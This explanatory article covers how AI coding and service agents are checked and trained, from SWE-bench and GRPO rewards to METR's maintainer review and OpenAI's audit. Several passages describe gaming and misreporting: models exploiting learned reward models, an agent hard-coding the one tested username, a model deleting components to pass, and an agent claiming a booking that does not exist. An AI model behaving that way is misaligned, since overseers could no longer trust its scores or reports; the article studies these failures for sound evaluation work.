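# Evaluating AI agents with and without a test: software compared with customer service and marketing

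## What makes a task easy or hard to check?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a code editor or a customer database. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), defines an agent more briefly as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and plan marketing, and evaluating an agent means deciding whether it did such work well. Evaluators can usually test software by running the code and seeing what happens. Customer service and marketing mostly have no equivalent test, which makes agents in those fields harder to compare and train.

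Suppose an agent gets three jobs: fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password, respond to an angry customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle, and create an email campaign for a shop to win back subscribers who have stopped buying. How would anyone know if the agent had done one of these jobs badly?

You can check a fix for the login bug by trying to log in with an empty password. If the site lets you in, the fix failed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nearly the same case in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The grading there relies mainly on two small test programs, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. They return a result in seconds, and nobody disputes it.

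Some parts of the refund task are easier to check than others. In Anthropic's version, a program can look up whether the ticket is closed, whether the refund was processed, and whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less. But Anthropic also wants to know whether the agent showed empathy, which no database records. So a second language model, called an AI judge, grades the conversation against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Even so, two readers can disagree about whether the same reply is empathetic or grovelling without either being wrong.

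The email campaign is probably the hardest of the three to check, though it looks easy. The shop can count opens and clicks by evening, but the owner wanted profit, which comes in over the following months and is also affected by Christmas, a price cut and whatever competitors did. Clicks are a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the result that matters. An email that gets plenty of clicks but annoys half the list will look like a success for quite a while.

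Researchers use the word "verifier" for anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite or a model that grades text. A verifier can pass bad work, which is called a false accept, or fail good work, which is called a false reject. A task is verifiable if an agreed automatic check can decide success quickly, cheaply and consistently. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

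A verifier can be used to train a model as well as to score it. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In coding and mathematics, the reward is often just the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with rewards based on people's preferences. With preferences, the hard part is working out what people want from noisy, conflicting answers. A reliable verifier mostly removes that difficulty, but producing any attempt that earns a 1 is still hard.

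### What AI learns fastest: two claims

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, started from the familiar fact that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a moment to look over. Wei then proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" Wei means five things:

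1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on a geometry problem that has all five properties: find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side one. Anyone can confirm that the small hexagons fit, a computer can repeat the check thousands of times, and the smaller the outer hexagon, the better the solution. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property, but averaging many passes and fails still gives a graded number.

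Someone often has to do work in advance to make a task easy to check. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, but Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without one, marking it is almost as hard as solving it. Similarly, the login bug is quick to check because someone had already worked out what a correct login page should refuse. Wei treats this preparation as an opportunity, since a check made once can be reused for any number of attempts.

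Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in November 2025 that a neural network can learn to do a job extremely well if it can "practice" the job (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the model can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. A commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes his shorter version, that older software automates what you can specify and AI automates what you can verify.

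Wei's list leaves out how easily a task can be reset, which matters a good deal outside software. A developer can restore a codebase to yesterday's state in seconds, but a company can't undo a bad reply that the kettle customer has already read, or pull an email back out of fifty thousand inboxes. The company can reset a conversation if another language model plays the customer (a simulated user), but the agent is then practising on an imitation of a customer.

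Both are claims about what AI learns fastest, and the success of coding agents is not enough to establish them, because coding has other advantages. Vivek Haldar notes in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that the people who build the models are programmers who use them all day, and that the web is full of written explanations of how programmers work. Karpathy added a commercial reason in April 2026, saying that coding is worth more to business customers, so the labs put more of their people on it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

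### Why checks fail

A task can be hard to check because people disagree about what counts as a bad result. Even when they agree, they may have to wait too long to see the result, or they may see it but be unable to tell what caused it. A check can also work well but take as much effort as doing the task. These problems often occur together, but they have different remedies.

**Disagreement.** *Good Benchmarks* (Ivan Bercovich, 2026) describes how contributors to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs for agents, choose tasks. They reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". Bercovich's rough rule is to keep a task if two experts, each writing a verifier from the task description without conferring, would produce verifiers that accept the same solutions. Fixing the login bug would probably meet this standard, but the reply to the kettle customer would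 not, at least on tone.

Some disagreement about the right output comes only from missing information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the distinction precise. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone has seen the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the request removes. The ratio R = I(X;Y) / H(Y) is a ceiling on how reliable any model can be, however large. The shortfall, 1 − R, splits into a part that more context would remove and a part that no context would. For example, whether a customer is owed a refund depends on the shop's policy and the date of purchase, so giving the agent both removes the doubt. But whether the reply should apologise before it explains the policy may have no settled answer.

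Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both parts of the gap are zero, ideally verifiable if only context is missing, and unverifiable if some of the gap is subjective. It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of gap a task has. Majumdar notes that the top scores on writing benchmarks have mostly clustered well below full marks and takes this as a hint of a subjective gap, but a poor grader could produce the same pattern.

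People can also agree in their judgements without being able to say what those judgements are based on. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as which code changes maintainers merged and which stories readers voted up. They then predicted the judgements in three ways: with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and with a model that learned directly from the texts and judgements. Anything the third method predicts that the second doesn't is a shared preference that the written criteria don't cover. They estimate that programs and written criteria together capture at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in a group of fields that includes creative writing and peer review.

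Even in software, the gap on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 28%. The labels record whether people merged, upvoted or rewarded something, and a maintainer can turn down a correct patch because it is ugly, so the gap doesn't mean that a quarter of what makes code correct is impossible to put into words. Spangher and colleagues call the remainder a "gap" because they ruled out rival explanations without showing directly that it is unspoken knowledge.

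Errors are easier to confirm when the question has a clear answer than when it calls for judgment. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. A panel reviewed suspected errors in their notes and confirmed 32.2% of those in doses and measurements, but 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A dose is right or wrong, but somebody has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Perhaps more of the suspected omissions were false alarms. If they weren't, counting only confirmed errors badly understates the number of omissions.

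One partial remedy is to score different aspects of an answer separately. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) recommends doing this for validity, completion and presentation when a request has many acceptable answers. The kettle reply could then get full marks for paying the refund and poor marks for wording, and whoever trains the agent would know to work on the wording.

A task is harder to check when its results take a long time to appear. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits across a population. Haldar makes the same point about marketing, where engagement shows up months later, and about legal advice, where the case may run for years. This delay slows training. A test suite that runs in one minute can score 1,440 attempts a day, one after another, while a campaign that needs three months to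 show its profit allows four rounds of learning a year. A company can run many campaigns at once, but it still has to wait three months before the next batch can benefit from the last.

**Hidden causes.** Suppose the shop waits the three months and sales are up. The email may have caused the increase, or December shopping may have. Waiting longer won't help, because the shop can't rerun those months without the email to see what the same subscribers would have bought. The usual remedy is to leave a random part of the list out of the mailing and compare the two groups. Software can also fail late, as when a fault slowly uses up memory and crashes a server weeks later, but an engineer can usually reproduce the crash and trace it to a line of code.

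**Effort.** Sometimes checking a result takes too much work to be worthwhile, even when the criterion is clear and the answer is available immediately. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to do the addition again. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a more common version, in which people hand research over to agents. It argues that to check the result, a person has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning and then decide whether each departure from the expected path is harmless or an error. Someone who had done the research themselves would have gained that understanding along the way.

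How hard a task is to check also depends on who is checking. In an example from the O'Reilly commentary, the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some big errors, along with many subtle ones that only he would have noticed. Bray could check the biography in one reading, but anyone else would have had to ask him.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating work keeps falling as computing power grows, while human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying it high. They note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. This pattern fits the model but doesn't test it, because they noticed it afterwards. They worry about work that is cheap to automate but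 too expensive to verify, because competition gives firms a reason to deploy it unchecked.

Here is how the agent's three jobs fare:

| | Do people agree what counts as bad? | Does the result come quickly? | Is the cause clear? | Is checking cheaper than doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login bug | Yes, for the fault itself; less so for the style of the code | Yes, in seconds | Yes | Yes, once someone has written the tests |
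| Refund reply | Yes for the payment, no for the tone | Payment at once; the customer's loyalty much later | Partly: the kettle may have lost the customer already | Yes for the payment; judging the conversation means reading it |
| Email campaign | Mostly, if the owner has settled on profit | Clicks in hours, profit in months | No, without a comparison group | Yes for clicks; a proper comparison can cost more than the email |

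### Is checking really easier than doing?

A lot of optimism about supervising AI rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike states this as a general principle and gives the example of finding bugs in a large codebase. People are bad at this, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, they can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

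Checking a task is sometimes harder than doing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The intuition that checking is easier probably comes from sudokus, passwords and equations, which people remember as examples because they are easy to check.

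The universal rule's failure matters less than one might expect. Someone who orders a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. They will reject some good programs, but they will get one they can trust. Leike's example also holds, because confirming a particular bug is a much smaller job than certifying that a codebase has none. Verifier's law doesn't depend on the universal rule either. It is about tasks that are easy to check, and Wei says that some tasks take longer to check than to do.

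The objection means we can't assume that a job is easy to check just because it is hard to do. The shop owner may find it very difficult to write a good campaign, and just as difficult to tell whether the agent has written one.

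## How do compilers and tests score and train a coding agent?

Long before coding agents existed, programmers built automatic checks, such as compilers and tests, to catch their own mistakes. AI developers now use the same checks to grade and train agents. A small bug in real software shows what each check can and can't catch.

Django is a free framework for building websites in Python. It used to check each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits, underscores and the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The `^` marks the start of the name and the `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that the Enter key produces. The programmer Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django would therefore accept a username that ended in a newline.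 A site could then have two users whose names both appeared on the screen as "joe". Django now replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

### One bug, five checks

A **compiler** translates source code into a form that the computer can run, and it stops if the code breaks the grammar of the language. Code that compiles is well formed, but it may not do what it was meant to do. The faulty pattern, for example, compiles because it is grammatical Python.

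A **type checker** looks for values of the wrong kind, such as a number where the program needs text. Some languages build type checking into the compiler, while Python programmers run it as a separate tool. The username pattern is text both before and after the fix, so a type checker reports no error in either version.

A **unit test** runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Django already had unit tests for usernames, and an old copy, *test_validators.py*, is in the archive of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. These tests require the code to accept names such as "joe" and "René" and reject names such as "o'connell" and "jean marc". The buggy code passes all of them, because nobody had thought to test a name containing a newline.

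Compilers and type checkers establish something fairly weak about every possible run of a program. A unit test establishes something much stronger, that the answer is right, but only for the inputs somebody chose, and there are far more possible inputs, such as usernames, than anyone could try.

The developers who fixed the bug added a name ending in a newline to the list of names to reject, as a later copy in the Debian archive shows. The old code fails this test and the new code passes it. It then also serves as a **regression test**, which programmers rerun after every change to check that what used to work still does. The older cases matter too, because a careless programmer could "fix" the bug by rejecting every username, and the test for "joe" would then fail. But regression tests protect only the behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

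**Running the program** can reveal problems that tests of separate pieces miss, such as two parts that work alone but not together. An engineer could give the username check a name with a newline and watch the check accept it. That would show how the check handles that particular name, but only if the engineer thought to try it.

People noticed what the checks had missed. Grosse noticed the newline at the end of a name. A reviewer of the fix then pointed out that the new tests didn't cover a newline at the start. A developer found that Django already rejected such names and left that half of the pattern unchanged.

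### How an old bug fix becomes a benchmark task

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, people report bugs in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". A project's maintainers merge the pull requests they accept. A merged pull request often contains a fix and new tests for it, and those tests can also check other attempts at the same fix. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from such pull requests.

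SWE-bench started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. A program then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference fix.

Next they installed the project as it stood before the change, added the new tests, ran the tests and recorded which ones passed. Then they applied the reference fix and ran the tests again. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether an agent has solved the problem. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which shows whether the agent has broken anything else.

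Jimenez and colleagues removed every task without a fail-to-pass test and any project that wouldn't install or run. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests called a function that the reference fix introduced, because an agent would have to guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks.

The Django username bug is one of them. The agent receives the text of the bug report and a copy of Django from before the fix, but not the new tests. To score its work, a program restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's changes and runs everything. The attempt counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. Grosse's suggested fix, with `\A` at the start of the pattern and `\Z` at the end, differs slightly from the one Django adopted but behaves the same way here and would pass.

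The median SWE-bench task has one test that the fix must make pass and 51 that must keep passing. On average, the reference fix changes about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the top score at 80.9% on a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had reviewed. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, partly because some tests rejected correct fixes.

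The same method can produce training tasks, where the number of tasks matters more. Getting an old project to run is usually the hard part, since it may need particular versions of a dozen other programs. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the installation for each version of each project by hand. Developers have since given that job to agents. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that raised the share of successful installations from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 checkable tasks in 12 programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes more than 10,000 tasks in nine languages, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an effort to build a million.

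### Feedback during the work, reward during training

An agent can use a test while it is working. It runs the test, reads that the code accepted a name ending in a newline, changes the pattern and tries again. The error message helps with this job because it becomes part of the text the model is reading. But the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so nothing from this session will help the agent with the next newline bug unless someone saves a note about it.

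In training, the result of the check becomes the reward, which the training software uses to adjust the model's parameters after the attempt. The reward doesn't need to appear in the model's input, and the adjusted parameters carry over to later jobs.

The same test could give the agent feedback as it works and decide its reward, but developers have a good reason to hide the tests that decide the reward. Django's new test uses the name "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. An agent that could see this test could add a line of code rejecting that exact name and earn the full reward, while the code still accepted every other name with a newline. If the test is hidden, the agent has to rely on the project's existing tests and any it writes itself.

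### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* uses the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a fixed rule sets the reward. The main alternative is to use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Even for code, it wasn't obvious at first that raw test results would work better than a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) argued that pass or fail was a noisy signal when a problem had only a few tests, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on the test results. This worked better than the raw results on its own programming problems. Seven months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) went back to fixed rules for mathematics and code, because DeepSeek had found that models in long training runs came to exploit learned reward models.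 The two decisions are compatible, because a reward model can help when there are few tests but becomes less reliable the more a model is trained against it.

Many RLVR systems use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works like this:

1. The training software picks a task that has a check.
2. The model attempts the task several times, each time from a fresh copy of the starting files. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
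3. The software runs the check on each attempt and records a reward.
4. It compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the words and commands in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. A limit keeps any single update small.
6. It moves on to other tasks and repeats the process with the updated model.

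An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the group's average score as its estimate instead, so the comparison in step 4 avoids the heavy computation that second model requires.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the username bug. Django has two username checks with the same fault, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Two attempts fix both, three fix only one, and three fix neither. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the two attempts that fix both checks get 1 and the other six get 0.

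The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. To get it, square each reward's distance from the mean, average the squares and take the square root:

√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (This version divides by the size of the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give about +1.62 and −0.54.)

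The size of the push depends on how rare the result was:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success among seven failures gets a strong push, which seems sensible, since it may be the model's first solution to the task. But a lone failure among seven successes gets an equally strong push the other way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards tasks where the results vary little. Some researchers have proposed not dividing by the standard deviation, but this would also reduce the weight of rare successes on hard tasks.

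The basic version of GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not that word helped. If an agent spends ten minutes reading irrelevant files and then fixes the bug, training makes both the reading and the fix more likely. This effect tends to cancel out over many attempts if such reading is no more common among successes than among failures.

### When every attempt gets the same result

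If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model doesn't change, and the computation used for the attempts is wasted.

This is common on hard tasks. If each attempt has probability q of passing, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same result is q^G + (1 − q)^G. For eight attempts, that is 43% when the model passes one time in ten and 66% when it passes one time in twenty. It also happens on easy tasks, and it gets worse as training succeeds because the model passes every attempt on more tasks.

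One remedy is to discard such groups and draw new tasks until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) did this while training a model on competition mathematics. Adding it as the last of several improvements raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding groups steers training towards tasks of medium difficulty, since the hardest tasks are most likely to produce eight failures. It gives harder tasks more attempts instead. With 64 attempts rather than eight, a task that the model passes one time in twenty would produce a useless group only about 4% of the time, but it would need eight times as much computing.

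Another remedy is to give partial credit. In the username example, the three attempts that fixed one of the two faulty checks scored 0, the same as the three that fixed neither. If the half-finished fixes scored 0.5 instead, their advantage would rise from −0.58 to about +0.16, and that of the three others would drop to −1.12. The model would then learn something even from a group with no complete fix. But training would also make a half-finished fix slightly more likely, at least until complete fixes became common enough to raise the average score above 0.5.

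### A training run from October 2026

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used partial credit of this kind to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wanted to know whether training on one set of coding tasks would also improve the model's scores on benchmarks made by other people. All three work at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

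The study used 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for it. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes an existing codebase, and hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests grade the result, much as in SWE-bench. In the other 700, the agent produces something in a working computer environment, and a hidden program inspects what it produced.

The reward is the fraction of the requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent fails any pass-to-pass test. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing behaviours scores 0, so the agent can't raise its score by breaking old features to add new ones. The model went through the tasks about once, making eight attempts at each, for a total of nearly 14,000.

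Mehta and colleagues then compared the model before and after training on six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the tasks ask for | Number of tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes across several files | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
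| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line jobs | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line jobs | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take hours to build | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The largest gain is the least certain, since the model solved only five tasks out of 20 instead of one. Three of the six intervals include zero. The pooled result is much more certain, with an average gain of 7 points and an interval from 3 to 11. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, so nobody could have written the tasks to suit those benchmarks. The model also improved on the two benchmarks that used different tools and instructions from those in training.

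The study included only one training run, though, and no comparison run on ordinary GitHub tasks. It is good evidence that this training helped with other coding work, but it can't show whether the experts' tasks were better than cheaper ones would have been.

The untrained model's failures were mostly near misses. In Mehta and colleagues' own runs on DeepSWE, half of its failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. They also read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after, and found four changes in how the model worked.

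The trained model became better at finishing the whole specification. One task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137.

After training, the model also tested what the task required, not only what it had built. In one task, the code had to handle functions with and without names. The untrained model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions, tested only those and found no problem. The trained model first tested the named example in the specification, then several other forms.

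The trained model took more care not to break things. On a task to stop a website's pages from jumping around as they loaded, the untrained model succeeded partly by deleting two components it should have kept, while the trained model first noted what had to stay.

Finally, the trained model found ways to check its work when it had nothing to compare it with. One task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, on a computer with no existing program for that format. The model first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files and check whether they unpacked correctly.

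Despite the extra checking, the median number of steps per attempt fell by about a third on DeepSWE, from 150 to 98, and by about a quarter on Terminal-Bench 3, to 78.

Mehta and colleagues link each change to the training setup. For example, an agent that can't see the grader's tests has a reason to write good ones of its own, and an agent that loses its whole reward for one broken feature has a reason to be careful. This is plausible, but they didn't train a second model with visible tests or without the penalty to check whether the habits would disappear. They also chose the pairs from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples show how it succeeded where the untrained model failed, but not how often it works this way.

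## Is code that passes its tests good code?

Often it isn't, because tests check only part of what developers want from a change. They want it to fix the problem, leave everything else working and be clear enough for someone else to modify next year. Tests can cover the first two fairly well if somebody has written the right ones, but they mostly ignore the third. They can also be wrong in both directions, as these variations on the Django username bug show:

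| | The code is good | The code is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **It passes the tests** | Correct verdict: it rejects every username that ends in a newline | False accept: it rejects only the one username in the test |
| **It fails the tests** | False reject: it fixes the bug, but the test calls a function by a name the agent couldn't have known | Correct verdict: it still lets the newline through |

False accepts raise a benchmark score and false rejects lower it, so a score can be accurate even when many of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose an agent writes good code on 50 tasks out of 100, and the tests reject 10 of the good solutions and accept 10 bad ones. The score is 50%, which is correct, but 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

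### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

The best evidence on false accepts comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). "PR" is short for pull request. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, paid four maintainers to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests.

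The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

METR sensibly didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, 79.5% said they would be likely to accept a person's addition to the tests without further explanation if it had passed the automatic checks. Only 61.5% said the same of an AI's. The maintainers may still have guessed the source of some patches, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns.

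Maintainers also disagree about what is good enough to merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, down from 34.9 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

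The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from about 16 to 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the low end.

To check whether the maintainers were just being too strict, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

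The maintainers' reasons for turning down a patch fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality:** the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't solve the problem.

A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is clearly a false accept. Whether badly written code that works is also a false accept depends on what the tests were meant to show. SWE-bench never presented its tests as a measure of style, but people who read "solves 70% of real issues" may well assume that a maintainer would accept the code.

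The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing patches that didn't really work. With Claude Opus 4, mainly, patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

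METR also expressed the gap as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

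It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, that difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without GPT-5, which didn't lead this benchmark when released, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

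METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while a human developer would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, and all the patches came from one benchmark and one agent setup. The newest model dates from September 2025, which is old for this field.

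In a smaller study published in August 2025, METR estimated how much work such patches need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and would not have merged any of them as submitted, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while people had taken about 1.3 hours to do the original tasks, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. These reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects and knew that an AI had written the code, two weaknesses that the 2026 study corrected.

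Newer models may have narrowed the gap. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that recent models seem to speed up experienced open-source developers, while models from early 2025 slowed them down.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eight made the program slower at one of the three workload sizes tried, and 14 changed the program's behavior in a way the description didn't mention. Most of the tests that came with merged fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. Maintainers are good at noticing ugly code, but they can't tell how fast a program runs by reading it.

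### When good code fails

OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which led it to drop SWE-bench Verified, mostly found the opposite error. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

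OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where you would expect to find the broken ones, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. Still, every one of them had passed review by three engineers when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024.

METR found fewer false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and a task with an unfair test can still receive many bad patches. METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so if false rejects are more common than in its small sample, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

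### Remembering the answer

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests used a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the setting from a later version of Django, so the model added the setting and passed.

This is contamination, which means the model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its tasks come from popular public projects, whose code and release notes are widely available online. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out whatever they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the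 ID of the Django username task, produced the corrected pattern with `\Z` and the line numbers where it belonged.

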